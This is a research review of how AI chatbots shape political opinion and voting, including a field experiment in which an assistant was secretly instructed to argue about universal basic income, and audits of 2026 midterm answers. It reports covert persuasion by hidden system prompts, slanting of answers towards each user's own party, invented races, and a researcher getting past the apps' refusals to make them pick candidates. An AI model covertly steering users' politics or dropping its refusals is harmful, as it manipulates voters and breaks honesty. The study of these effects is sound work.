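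The comparison with the control group is more reliable, and it shows an effect of 1.5 to 2.3 points on the 100-point scale, depending on the model. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect, 2 or 3 points, for chatbots instructed to campaign. The two experiments differed in their candidates, timing and control groups, so the similarity may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that a mild, unintended lean can matter nearly as much as open argument, at least once people are discussing the candidates.

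A more obvious lean did not always have more effect. Llama 3 favoured Biden the most and moved undecided people the furthest, to an average of 57 points for Biden. But it hardly affected Trump supporters, who moved more after talking to the other two models. Some Trump supporters complained about the bias and ended up liking Biden less. The researchers assigned the models at random, but the models differed in more than their politics, so the result only hints that a subtle lean works better on opponents.

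These models are out of date, and today's assistants may not lean the same way. Newer experiments still find that people respond to slant. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 336 people either a neutral chatbot or one that framed US defence spending in terms of particular values. The framed versions significantly changed how much people chose to spend, without open partisanship or false claims.

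Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which people read popular chatbots' answers to simple questions about historical events. These summaries influenced readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had designed them to. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, calls the shift subtle and notes that it can occur even when the facts are accurate. This would expose more people to political influence, since many who never ask an assistant about a candidate ask it about history for school or out of curiosity.

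Assistants also suggest words while people write. Jakesch and colleagues studied such suggestions in 2023, but Fisher and colleagues report that some experiments of this kind found an influence and others did not. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence than the conversation experiments that a lean in everyday tasks changes opinions.

### What weakens the effect

People resist a chatbot more when they believe it opposes their party. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the other party. The strongest version of this message also showed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from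 that party. GPT-4.1 then tried to talk participants out of their belief.

Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a drop 28% smaller (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The warning may have reduced the AI's effect by more than this, because some people who state a mistaken belief once would state it less firmly the second time anyway, and a warning cannot reduce that part of the drop. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest.

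The warning reduced the chatbot's influence without showing that anything it wrote was biased, even though most economists would accept its arguments. A politician could reduce an assistant's influence by calling it biased, whether or not the accusation is true. If only one party's voters came to distrust an assistant, any lean in its answers would mostly affect people who already trusted it.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that do not mention a party. A general warning told people that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. A more specific version added that the AI had instructions to make the reader agree, or disagree, with the statement under discussion. An assistant could show the general warning to everyone, but the specific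 one, like the search banner that named the favoured candidate, requires someone to know about the lean and disclose it.

Just telling people that an AI wrote something seems to help less. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested policy messages that moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw an AI label believed it, but they moved 1.04 points less than people who believed a human had written the message, a difference that could be due to chance. The interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more, so a reduction of nearly a third is still possible, which would be about as large as the one from the partisan warning.

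People also do not reliably notice a chatbot's lean. About 54% of the people who used Fisher's biased chatbots recognised the bias, and their views seemed to shift as much as those of people who did not, though the sample was too small to be sure. Commercial bias may be harder to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), only 22.3% of people reported any steering when a chatbot actively promoted sponsored products.

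Campaigns that openly use AI to persuade voters risk losing their trust. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. People found contact less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy when it was meant to persuade them, and when it came from a chatbot rather than a human. Both features also lowered trust in the organisation responsible. A campaign that uses chatbots to contact voters would face these objections from the start, but people who ask their own assistant about a ballot measure have chosen the conversation and may not see it as an attempt to persuade them.

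## An assistant told to persuade covertly for eight weeks

Most of the chatbot experiments described so far paid people to discuss politics, so they can't show how often an assistant gets the chance to persuade someone who is using it for something else. Simon (2026) argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Velez and colleagues tested this with a field experiment in the summer of 2026. They had 3,160 registered voters use an AI assistant for about four weeks, then secretly instructed it to argue with some of them for another eight weeks.

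### Three groups and a hidden instruction

The researchers built their own platform, with the web search, voice and file features of a commercial assistant. Users could choose between DeepSeek V3.2 (the default) and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could bring a summary of their preferences. In the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to complete weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

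On 4 August, the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI).
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without the instruction.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

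Universal basic income (UBI) seemed a promising topic for stealth persuasion, in which an assistant slips political arguments into conversations about other things. American politicians rarely discuss UBI, so many voters have no firm opinion on it. It also relates to jobs, personal finances and automation, so an assistant has many chances to bring it up. An AI company might also want to promote it. OpenResearch, a nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has studied cash payments as a response to job losses from AI.

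The instruction described the model as a proponent or an opponent of UBI. It told the model to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, explain what UBI is, and add one or two sentences for or against it. The model could do this at most once per conversation, and only if the subject fit. A second AI model checked for mentions that seemed forced, and the platform deleted those that appeared in the last paragraph of a reply.

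### The effect on opinion

After eight weeks, participants answered three questions about a guaranteed income. The single-conversation group then had the overt conversation, while the others chatted with a bot about autumn. Everyone then answered the questions again. The figures below show movement towards the side the AI argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
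|---|---|---|
| All three questions, in standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same change in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, yes or no, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect is statistically significant only on the one-sided test that the researchers had registered, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. The usual two-sided confidence interval just touches zero. The researchers also asked one of the questions in seven weekly surveys. None showed a detectable effect, and the estimates did not clearly grow over time. Together, these results are strong evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence that there was any effect.

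The yes-or-no result is less precise. It is consistent with no effect, but also with an effect of nearly four points, which would matter in a close referendum. In the overt conversation, an effect of 0.36 SD corresponded to 21 points. If the same ratio held for the stealth group, its 0.034 SD would be about 2 points, which is also within the interval.

### How rarely the subject came up

A company with a popular assistant already has the audience that a campaign would have to pay for, but users still have to bring up a suitable subject before the assistant can try to persuade them.

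People in the stealth group each had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks. By one classifier's count, about 18 of these contained a message that could have led the assistant to mention UBI. It did so in only 11% of those 18, or about 3.4% of all conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Mentions were rare partly because the researchers chose not to give the assistant a more insistent instruction. That would have made it bring up UBI more often, but users would have been more likely to notice.

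The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see a mention of UBI. When they replayed opening messages from earlier conversations, the assistant mentioned UBI in 30% of cases when told to argue for it and 23% when told to argue against it. Those messages may have been unusually well suited to raising UBI, because participants were doing paid tasks at the time that included researching economic data. Five weeks into the experiment itself, only a third of the stealth group had seen a mention.

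The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily digest and, a week later, suggested economic topics on its home page. All three groups got both features. The share who had seen a mention rose to 60% in the last three weeks. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching 60% at the earlier pace would have taken another 11 weeks.

Most political subjects would have given the assistant even fewer chances to persuade. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. With the midterms weeks away, about 0.7% of conversations concerned them, close to the share Anthropic has reported for Claude. A company that wanted to change opinions on abortion would have to wait a long time for users to raise the subject, or have its assistant bring it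 up unprompted, as Grok did with South Africa in 2025.

### Why the mentions persuaded so little

The assistant did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned the topic. When it opposed UBI, it often acknowledged the policy's supposed benefits before expressing doubt. Only 44% of the stealth group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its side. Among those who completed the final survey, the share was about half, and the effect on these people was only 0.068 SD.

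If the rarity of the arguments had been the only problem, these people would have moved by 0.36 SD, as far as those who had the overt conversation. The average for the whole stealth group would then have been about half that, or 0.18 SD. The actual average was about a fifth of 0.18 SD, so the weakness of the arguments reduced the effect more than their rarity did.

One reason is probably length. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. So short a mention leaves little room for the many facts that made chatbots persuasive in earlier experiments.

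Another reason may be that the effect faded before the final survey. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, but some of the stealth group had last read about UBI weeks earlier. The estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.087 SD among those with an opening in the previous seven days. The researchers did not randomly assign these openings, so people with recent ones may have differed in other ways.

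A pilot on the same platform gives better evidence that the effect fades. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health. It gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero, about nine weeks after the instruction ended. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and they compared the one-sided assistant with a balanced one rather than an ordinary one.

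The pilot also shows that a hidden instruction can change opinions when people are sure to discuss the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a similar result for writing suggestions. In two experiments, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty. Biased suggestions moved people almost half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of them. About three-quarters of those who got AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The shift in opinion was about as large as the one from the overt conversation about UBI, so secrecy alone does not explain the small stealth effect.

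Weak models don't explain the result either. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, one conversation about UBI moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive. However, only 28% of participants in the field experiment switched to Claude during the eight weeks, so most of them saw only DeepSeek's arguments.

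It is less clear whether more exposure would have made the assistant more persuasive. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would give the assistant. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The effect on opinion was no larger among people with more predicted openings, which Velez and colleagues take as a sign that the message did little even when people received it.

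But the test could easily have missed a difference. If the effect were proportional to the number of persuasive conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and a comparison between groups of that size has a standard error of roughly 0.04 SD. The result is therefore evidence against the effect rising steeply with exposure, but not against a gradual rise.

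### The cost to the provider

Although the assistant rarely mentioned UBI, some users became suspicious. On five-point scales, the stealth group agreed more than the control group that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend (by 0.13 points) or keep using it (by 0.14 points). All four differences were larger than the 0.05-point change in opinion, but each was only just significant after correction for the number of questions.

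The two groups trusted the platform about equally and sent about the same number of messages. This is weak evidence about whether real customers would stay, because the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

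People noticed overt persuasion much more easily. They rated the overt conversation 1.55 SD higher than the conversation about autumn for trying to persuade them, and 1.28 SD higher for bias. The researchers also generated overt replies to 437 messages that had received stealth replies, and scored both with a model trained on human preferences. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of the pairs where the overt reply mentioned UBI. This was a simulation, but the result fits the users' own ratings.

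Public accusations of bias could also make people less willing to use an assistant and less trusting of it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who got the strongest warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party were 0.20 SD less willing to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions, and their trust in chatbots generally was 0.10 SD lower. Such a warning can reach people who would never have noticed the bias themselves.

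Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need overt persuasion to have much effect, and that this would drive users away and be easier to regulate. But an owner who wanted to win a particular election might accept losing some users. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do, so it doesn't show how many would leave.

### Limits in both directions

The experiment probably produced a larger effect than ordinary use would. The payments increased the number of conversations, and the added features steered some of them towards economics. Politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas similar to UBI, so people had less partisan reason to resist. The researchers expect smaller effects on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election.

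Other features probably made the effect smaller. The instruction was restrained, and participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks before the arguments began. The researchers also relied on the system prompt alone, whereas a company could train its model to persuade. According to LSE, models trained for persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were up to 51% more convincing. If training strengthened brief mentions by the same proportion, it would raise the stealth effect from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD. A company could gain more by making the mentions longer or more frequent, but users would then notice them more easily.

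The average effect also hides that opponents of UBI moved 0.057 SD towards it, while supporters moved 0.022 SD away. This difference fits the larger number of mentions in favour. The figure for opponents is more relevant to a company promoting UBI. The overt conversation moved supporters more than opponents, by 0.42 SD compared with 0.22 SD. The researchers made both comparisons after seeing the data.

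The participants differed from typical voters. The researchers emailed 4.97 million people in California, Florida and South Dakota, and fewer than one in 1,000 signed up. Of those randomized, 52% were Democrats, compared with 39% of registered voters in the three states, and 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72%. People who follow politics closely are often harder to persuade, but these volunteers may also have been more interested in AI, and it is hard to say which difference mattered more.

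The experiment also can't show how long either effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later when they saw how small the stealth effect was. If the overt conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in earlier experiments, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, which is still about four times the stealth effect at the end of the eight weeks. The tenfold difference in the headline result therefore partly reflects when the researchers measured each effect.

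### Political leans, biased sources and requests for advice

The experiment tested persuasion on one policy, which the assistant raised in conversations about other things. A company could instead slant its assistant's answers to every political question, and users would bring up the subjects themselves. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that discussing a policy with a model moved voters 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. Without steering, the same models had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance was worth detecting.

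That null result conflicts with the experiment by Potter and colleagues, in which models moved voters slightly towards Biden without being told to persuade them. Neither experiment followed people for weeks of ordinary use. A broad political lean would affect more conversations than an instruction about UBI, but Velez and colleagues point out that it would also give auditors more answers to test.

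Biased sources could also slant an assistant's answers without the company's involvement. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots gave only basic information about him, so he published a question-and-answer page on his campaign website. The chatbots later began to connect his personal history with his policies. The social-media pilot did something similar by instructing the assistant to search for and cite evidence of benefits, but the researchers did not test the sources separately from the arguments.

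The experiment also didn't test people who ask for a recommendation. They have already raised the subject and want an answer, which removes the main obstacle to covert persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested this with people choosing an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one. The share was 40.7% with a chatbot told to promote those titles without being noticed, and 61.2% with one told to promote them but not to hide it. Hiding the promotion made it less effective, but the share was still nearly double that for search. Voters usually have firmer views of candidates than readers have of unfamiliar books, but they may know just as little about some ballot measures and local races.

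## Assistants in the 2026 US midterm elections

About half of American adults were using AI chatbots by the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, but far fewer seem to have used them to learn about candidates or ballot measures. Estimates range from 8% to 40% of adults.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The lowest figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% were using chatbots to get election information. A news article on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), puts the share at 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. The margin of error for the whole sample was 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 8% and 40%.

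Of the people using chatbots for election information, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on issues, and 71% wanted to check something they had read or heard. Forty percent wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. These people make up about 3% of all adults, and they seem the most likely to change their votes because of an assistant's answer.

The 40% estimate comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, cites both figures and attributes the difference to how the question is asked. Other survey results support that explanation. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February about many uses of AI (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026), and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) covers a May Change Research poll of 1,892 registered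 voters.

| What people said | Month in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | October | 8% |
| Get news from chatbots | February | 13% |
| Are likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates (registered voters) | May | 15% |
| Search for information with chatbots | February | 42% |
| Use chatbots at all | February | 49% |
| Read AI summaries at the top of search results | February | 60% |

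The 40% probably includes other kinds of AI, such as search summaries, or use from before this campaign. If it counted only chatbots, about four in five chatbot users would have asked about elections, compared with 15% in Pew's October survey. The 8% is the better estimate of how many people deliberately asked a chatbot about the midterms, but it may be too low for the whole campaign because Pew finished its interviews more than two weeks before Election Day.

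People's predictions about their own behaviour are less useful. In AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), 14% of adults said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the 2024 presidential election. That is close to the 15% in the May 2026 poll, although chatbots had become much more popular by then.

In the May poll, 9% of people who were undecided about Congress expected to consult a chatbot, compared with 15% of those planning to vote for Democrats and 17% of those planning to vote for Republicans. Undecided voters were also less likely to use the other sources in the poll. Assistants may therefore have the least contact with the people whose votes are easiest to change.

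### AI summaries in search results

Many people who never open a chatbot still read answers written by AI. In the May poll, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. Google often puts an AI summary above its links, but *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* notes that nobody knows how many political searches produce one. The 60% who read such summaries may have read them on topics other than politics.

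Exposure through search could therefore be several times larger than through chatbots, though no survey has measured it well. The effect on each reader is probably smaller, because a search summary is short and does not respond to doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation persuades people more than a text of about 200 words. Epstein's group did find that answer boxes, which resemble these summaries, changed the stated votes of people who knew nothing about the candidates.

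### Political conversations with Claude

A company can count conversations directly instead of relying on people's memories. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) dates the sample to 21–27 September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reproduces the company's figures for the previous election.

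| Period | Conversations touching on politics | Conversations about elections or voting |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 overall | not given | under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the 2024 US election | not given | just over 1% |
| 21–27 September 2026 | 5.75% | 0.51% |
| Election Day 2026 | about 10% | over 5% |

The 2024 figures also include use of Claude through other companies' software, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. From the first of these to the second, the share of conversations about elections rose about tenfold. The timing matters because a chatbot's effect on opinion fades over weeks, and the effect of an answer read on the way to the polls has almost no time to fade.

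These percentages depend heavily on which conversations count as political. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Free Systems, used data Anthropic released for April and May. It counted only conversations mainly about politics or public records, which made up about 0.5% of American conversations, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Anthropic's 5.75% includes any conversation that touched on politics, public policy or social issues, such as help with a school essay on health care.

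The newsletter also tested whether elections cause people to ask more political questions. Eight states with enough data held primaries in May, and 22 others held them later. In the eight states, the political share of conversations rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in the other 22. This is an increase of about 20% relative to the states with later primaries. Only two of 210 topics increased more in the states with May primaries, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although eight states is a small sample.

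Few people asked Claude for a voting recommendation. Such requests made up about 0.01% of the September sample, or 25 conversations. EconoTimes reports that 0.01% was the upper end of the confidence interval, so the best estimate is lower. Even at 0.01%, only about one in 50 election conversations included such a request. In the spring data, 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

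This may be consistent with Pew's finding that 40% of election users wanted suggestions about how to choose, because Pew counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. Someone who had ten conversations about candidates' records and one about how to decide would be in Pew's 40%, though only one of their 11 conversations would involve a decision. Asking how to choose is also different from asking whom to vote for, and Pew's respondents were mostly using other chatbots and were doing so three weeks closer to the election.

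### From conversations to voters

Converting a share of conversations into a share of voters requires knowing how the conversations were spread among users. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations in a week, and 0.51% of the 20,000 conversations are about elections. Those 102 conversations could have come from 102 different people, about 10% of users, or from ten people who had about ten each, only 1% of users.

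People who use Claude for work may have dozens of conversations a day, which lowers the share of conversations that are about politics without reducing the number of people who ask about it. Some of Claude's users also are not eligible to vote or do not vote.

Claude is also a small part of the market. In Pew's February survey, 6% of adults said they used it, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini and 8% for Grok. Comparable figures on political use of the larger assistants would be more useful. Google's ATLAS report describes how people use Gemini, but according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, it does not separate political uses in enough detail. OpenAI does not appear to have published a similar breakdown for ChatGPT during the midterms.

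### Judges, ballot measures and school boards

Most election conversations with Claude were requests for information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic reports that for judicial races and ballot measures, which get little news coverage, users asked far more often for help comparing the choices or making up their minds.

David Rand, who co-authored the experiments with chatbots that campaigned for candidates, has used AI to help him decide how to vote. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he uploaded an hour-long video of a forum for school board candidates and asked which of them best matched his values. He voted based on that research, and friends who knew more about local politics agreed with his reasoning. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) also describes voters who asked AI to research their ballots, and in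 some cases to decide for them.

It makes sense to ask an assistant about these contests, because a ballot may list judges with no party labels and no easily found record, and an assistant can summarise what exists in seconds. But a political lean in its answers would have more influence here, because persuasion works better without party labels. Voters who have heard nothing else about a judge are also unlikely to notice a slanted or mistaken answer.

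Low-profile contests therefore combine high exposure with a potentially large effect on each person exposed. Journalists and rival campaigns also scrutinize them less than a Senate race. But a single political lean would not have a consistent effect across thousands of local contests, because it would need something relevant in each one, such as a judge's record on sentencing. Where there was little information, the assistant might repeat the claims of whichever candidate had the better website.

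### How memory changes ChatGPT's answers

Rand warned that AI tends to reflect users' biases back at them. The Algorithms+Elections Project tested this in the last four days of the campaign, from 31 October to 3 November. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

ChatGPT's memory feature lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations, so someone who has mentioned their job, church or union may get a different answer from someone who has not. The researchers therefore had participants install a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to support in Texas if the cost of living mattered most.

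The researchers put each question to each participant's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the two answers without memory showed how much difference to expect from chance. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers used memory. A rating model with its own political lean might misjudge all four answers, but much of that error would cancel out when the researchers compared them.

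With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The shift was statistically significant and was strongest for questions about news. Tone and sources were much the same with and without memory, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

Some individual answers changed by more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

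These results are preliminary. The 0.10 SD describes how the answers varied, and the audit did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A slant towards each user's own party would largely cancel out across the electorate, though it might strengthen the choices people had already made or make them keener to vote. A lean in the same direction for everyone would be a more serious problem for an election, but the audit's main results compare answers with and without memory, so they don't show whether ChatGPT had one.

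### Forcing a model to choose

Another test for this kind of lean came from Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked models from OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises the results, which TechCrunch first reported on 24 October.

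Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten. Both models, especially Grok, chose their usual party less often in districts where the other party dominates, but they still chose it most of the time. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts (85%), and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (65%).

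A forced choice shows which candidate a model prefers but not how strongly. A model that rated the Democrat very slightly higher in every race would choose the Democrat every time, just as a strongly partisan model would. The 92% and 97% figures therefore do not show that these models' ordinary answers are extremely one-sided.

OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its API, the interface developers use to build their own products, with a prompt that demanded a recommendation. The company pointed out that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. The consumer apps for both models did refuse in Convovo's test, and the Princeton audit found almost no recommendations in real accounts. Parikh later got the apps to choose by bypassing their restrictions with simple prompts, and the choices mostly matched the earlier ones.

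The objection is a good reason not to treat the 97% as a description of what voters saw, but it is less convincing as evidence that ChatGPT has no lean. Instructions that stop an assistant from naming a candidate may not change which facts it selects when someone asks where the candidates stand. Parikh argues that a lean could matter in these less direct conversations, which are much more common than requests for a name. Neither his test nor the Princeton audit measured lean in such conversations.

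The two models' preferences may have different origins. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 races with web search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to answer in five. This suggests that it acquired the preference in training. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. With search on, Grok's search results had included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the social network X in 41%, and the conservative group Turning Point Action's site in 23%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

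Parikh concluded that Grok's lean came from what it searched for and which sources it used. The results fit that conclusion, but every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (fragments of words) of text that the researchers had not written and could not see. This text may have been harmless. If it contained instructions on how to search, however, the lean could have come from those instructions rather than from the web.

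### Mistakes about who is running

An assistant can affect a vote just by getting the ballot wrong. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a Washington Post investigation in which reporters asked chatbots for voter guides, and the chatbots sometimes invented races or misidentified candidates. CyberScoop describes another study, in which chatbots linked to a state election website less than 40% of the time. Some answers named only the Republican and the Democrat, so a voter could have thought that nobody else was running. Such omissions hurt small parties whether or not the assistant favors one of the two large ones.

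### Chatbots built as voter guides

Researchers have tried to avoid such mistakes by building chatbots that answer only from official or nonpartisan material. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested one with 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election. Each voter was assigned one of three ballot propositions, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could question the chatbot, BallotBot, which ran on a small OpenAI model and answered from part of the state's official voter guide. The other half read the same part of the guide on a web page.

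Participants then answered five quiz questions with their chatbot or guide still open. On in-depth questions, whose answers were deep in the text, the guide's readers got 75.7% right and BallotBot's users scored 13.7 percentage points higher. BallotBot made no difference on questions answered in the first page or two of the guide. Its users were about half as likely as the guide's readers to be highly confident in a wrong answer to an in-depth question. After using BallotBot, 11.6% of participants clicked through to read about another proposition, compared with 6.8% of the guide's readers.

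The advantage in knowledge was gone a week later, when the two groups did equally well on a similar quiz without the chatbot or the guide. BallotBot had helped people find facts, but they remembered no more than the people who had used the guide. This matters less for someone who has the assistant open while filling in a postal ballot.

After the election, Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on whether participants said they had voted or on how they had voted. Only 913 participants were still answering by then. With about 450 people in each group, a simple comparison of "yes" votes has a margin of error of more than 6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect large enough to decide a close referendum. It also compared a chatbot with a guide containing the same information, so it doesn't show how either affects a voter who would otherwise have read nothing.

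*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for mobilization. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used a chatbot based on nonpartisan sources reported stronger intentions to vote in the 2024 election. They also felt more positive about the other party's supporters and rated the chatbot's information as trustworthy and unbiased. But intending to vote is much easier than voting, and BallotBot had no detectable effect even on self-reported turnout.

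Users' trust does not show that a guide is neutral, either, because many people who used biased chatbots in earlier experiments did not notice the bias. But anyone can check a voter guide's answers against the official text, which is harder to do for an assistant that searches the whole web.

### Election banners

An assistant can send people to an official source instead of relying on the model's answer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that appears on Claude.ai when someone asks about voter registration, polling places, election dates or what is on the ballot. For the midterms, the banner linked to TurboVote, a service from the nonprofit Democracy Works. Anthropic first used such banners in 2024.

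In October 2026 Anthropic also announced that Claude would give state-specific answers about where to vote and what identification to bring. The information came from Democracy Works, which collects it from state and local election offices and reviews it. For other questions about events after its training, Claude depends on web search. In Anthropic's own tests in April, which used more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. The remaining answers relied on training data that could be out of date.

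Claude's banner, unlike Facebook's 2010 reminder, appears only to people who have already asked about voting, but it could still help someone who was about to miss a registration deadline or go to the wrong polling place. To find out how many votes the banner adds, Anthropic would have to withhold it from some users at random and check voter records afterwards, as Facebook did. Some of those users might miss their chance to vote as a result, though a company could avoid this by testing two versions of the banner.

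## How much sway a widely used assistant could have

No experiment has recorded how an assistant's answers change real votes, so any estimate has to combine results from different settings.

| Change tested | How people met it | Outcome | Effect | Length | Similarity to an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook reminder with friends' faces, 2010 | Opened Facebook that day | Turnout in official records | +0.39 points | One day | Low: a notice on a page |
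| Search results reordered for a candidate, India, 2014 | Researchers asked them to search | Stated vote | 3.6 points | One sitting | Medium: people want an answer but choose among links |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | Accepted payment to deactivate | Reported vote | Trump's margin 2.6 points lower | Six weeks | Low: a whole platform disappears |
| X's algorithm switched on, 2023 | Accepted payment to stay on an assigned feed | Opinions on issues | 0.12 SD | Seven weeks | Medium: ordinary use, but no conversation |
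| Chatbot campaigning for Trump or Harris, 2024 | Paid to discuss the candidates | Rating out of 100 | 2 to 3 points | One conversation | Medium: a real dialogue, but an arranged one |
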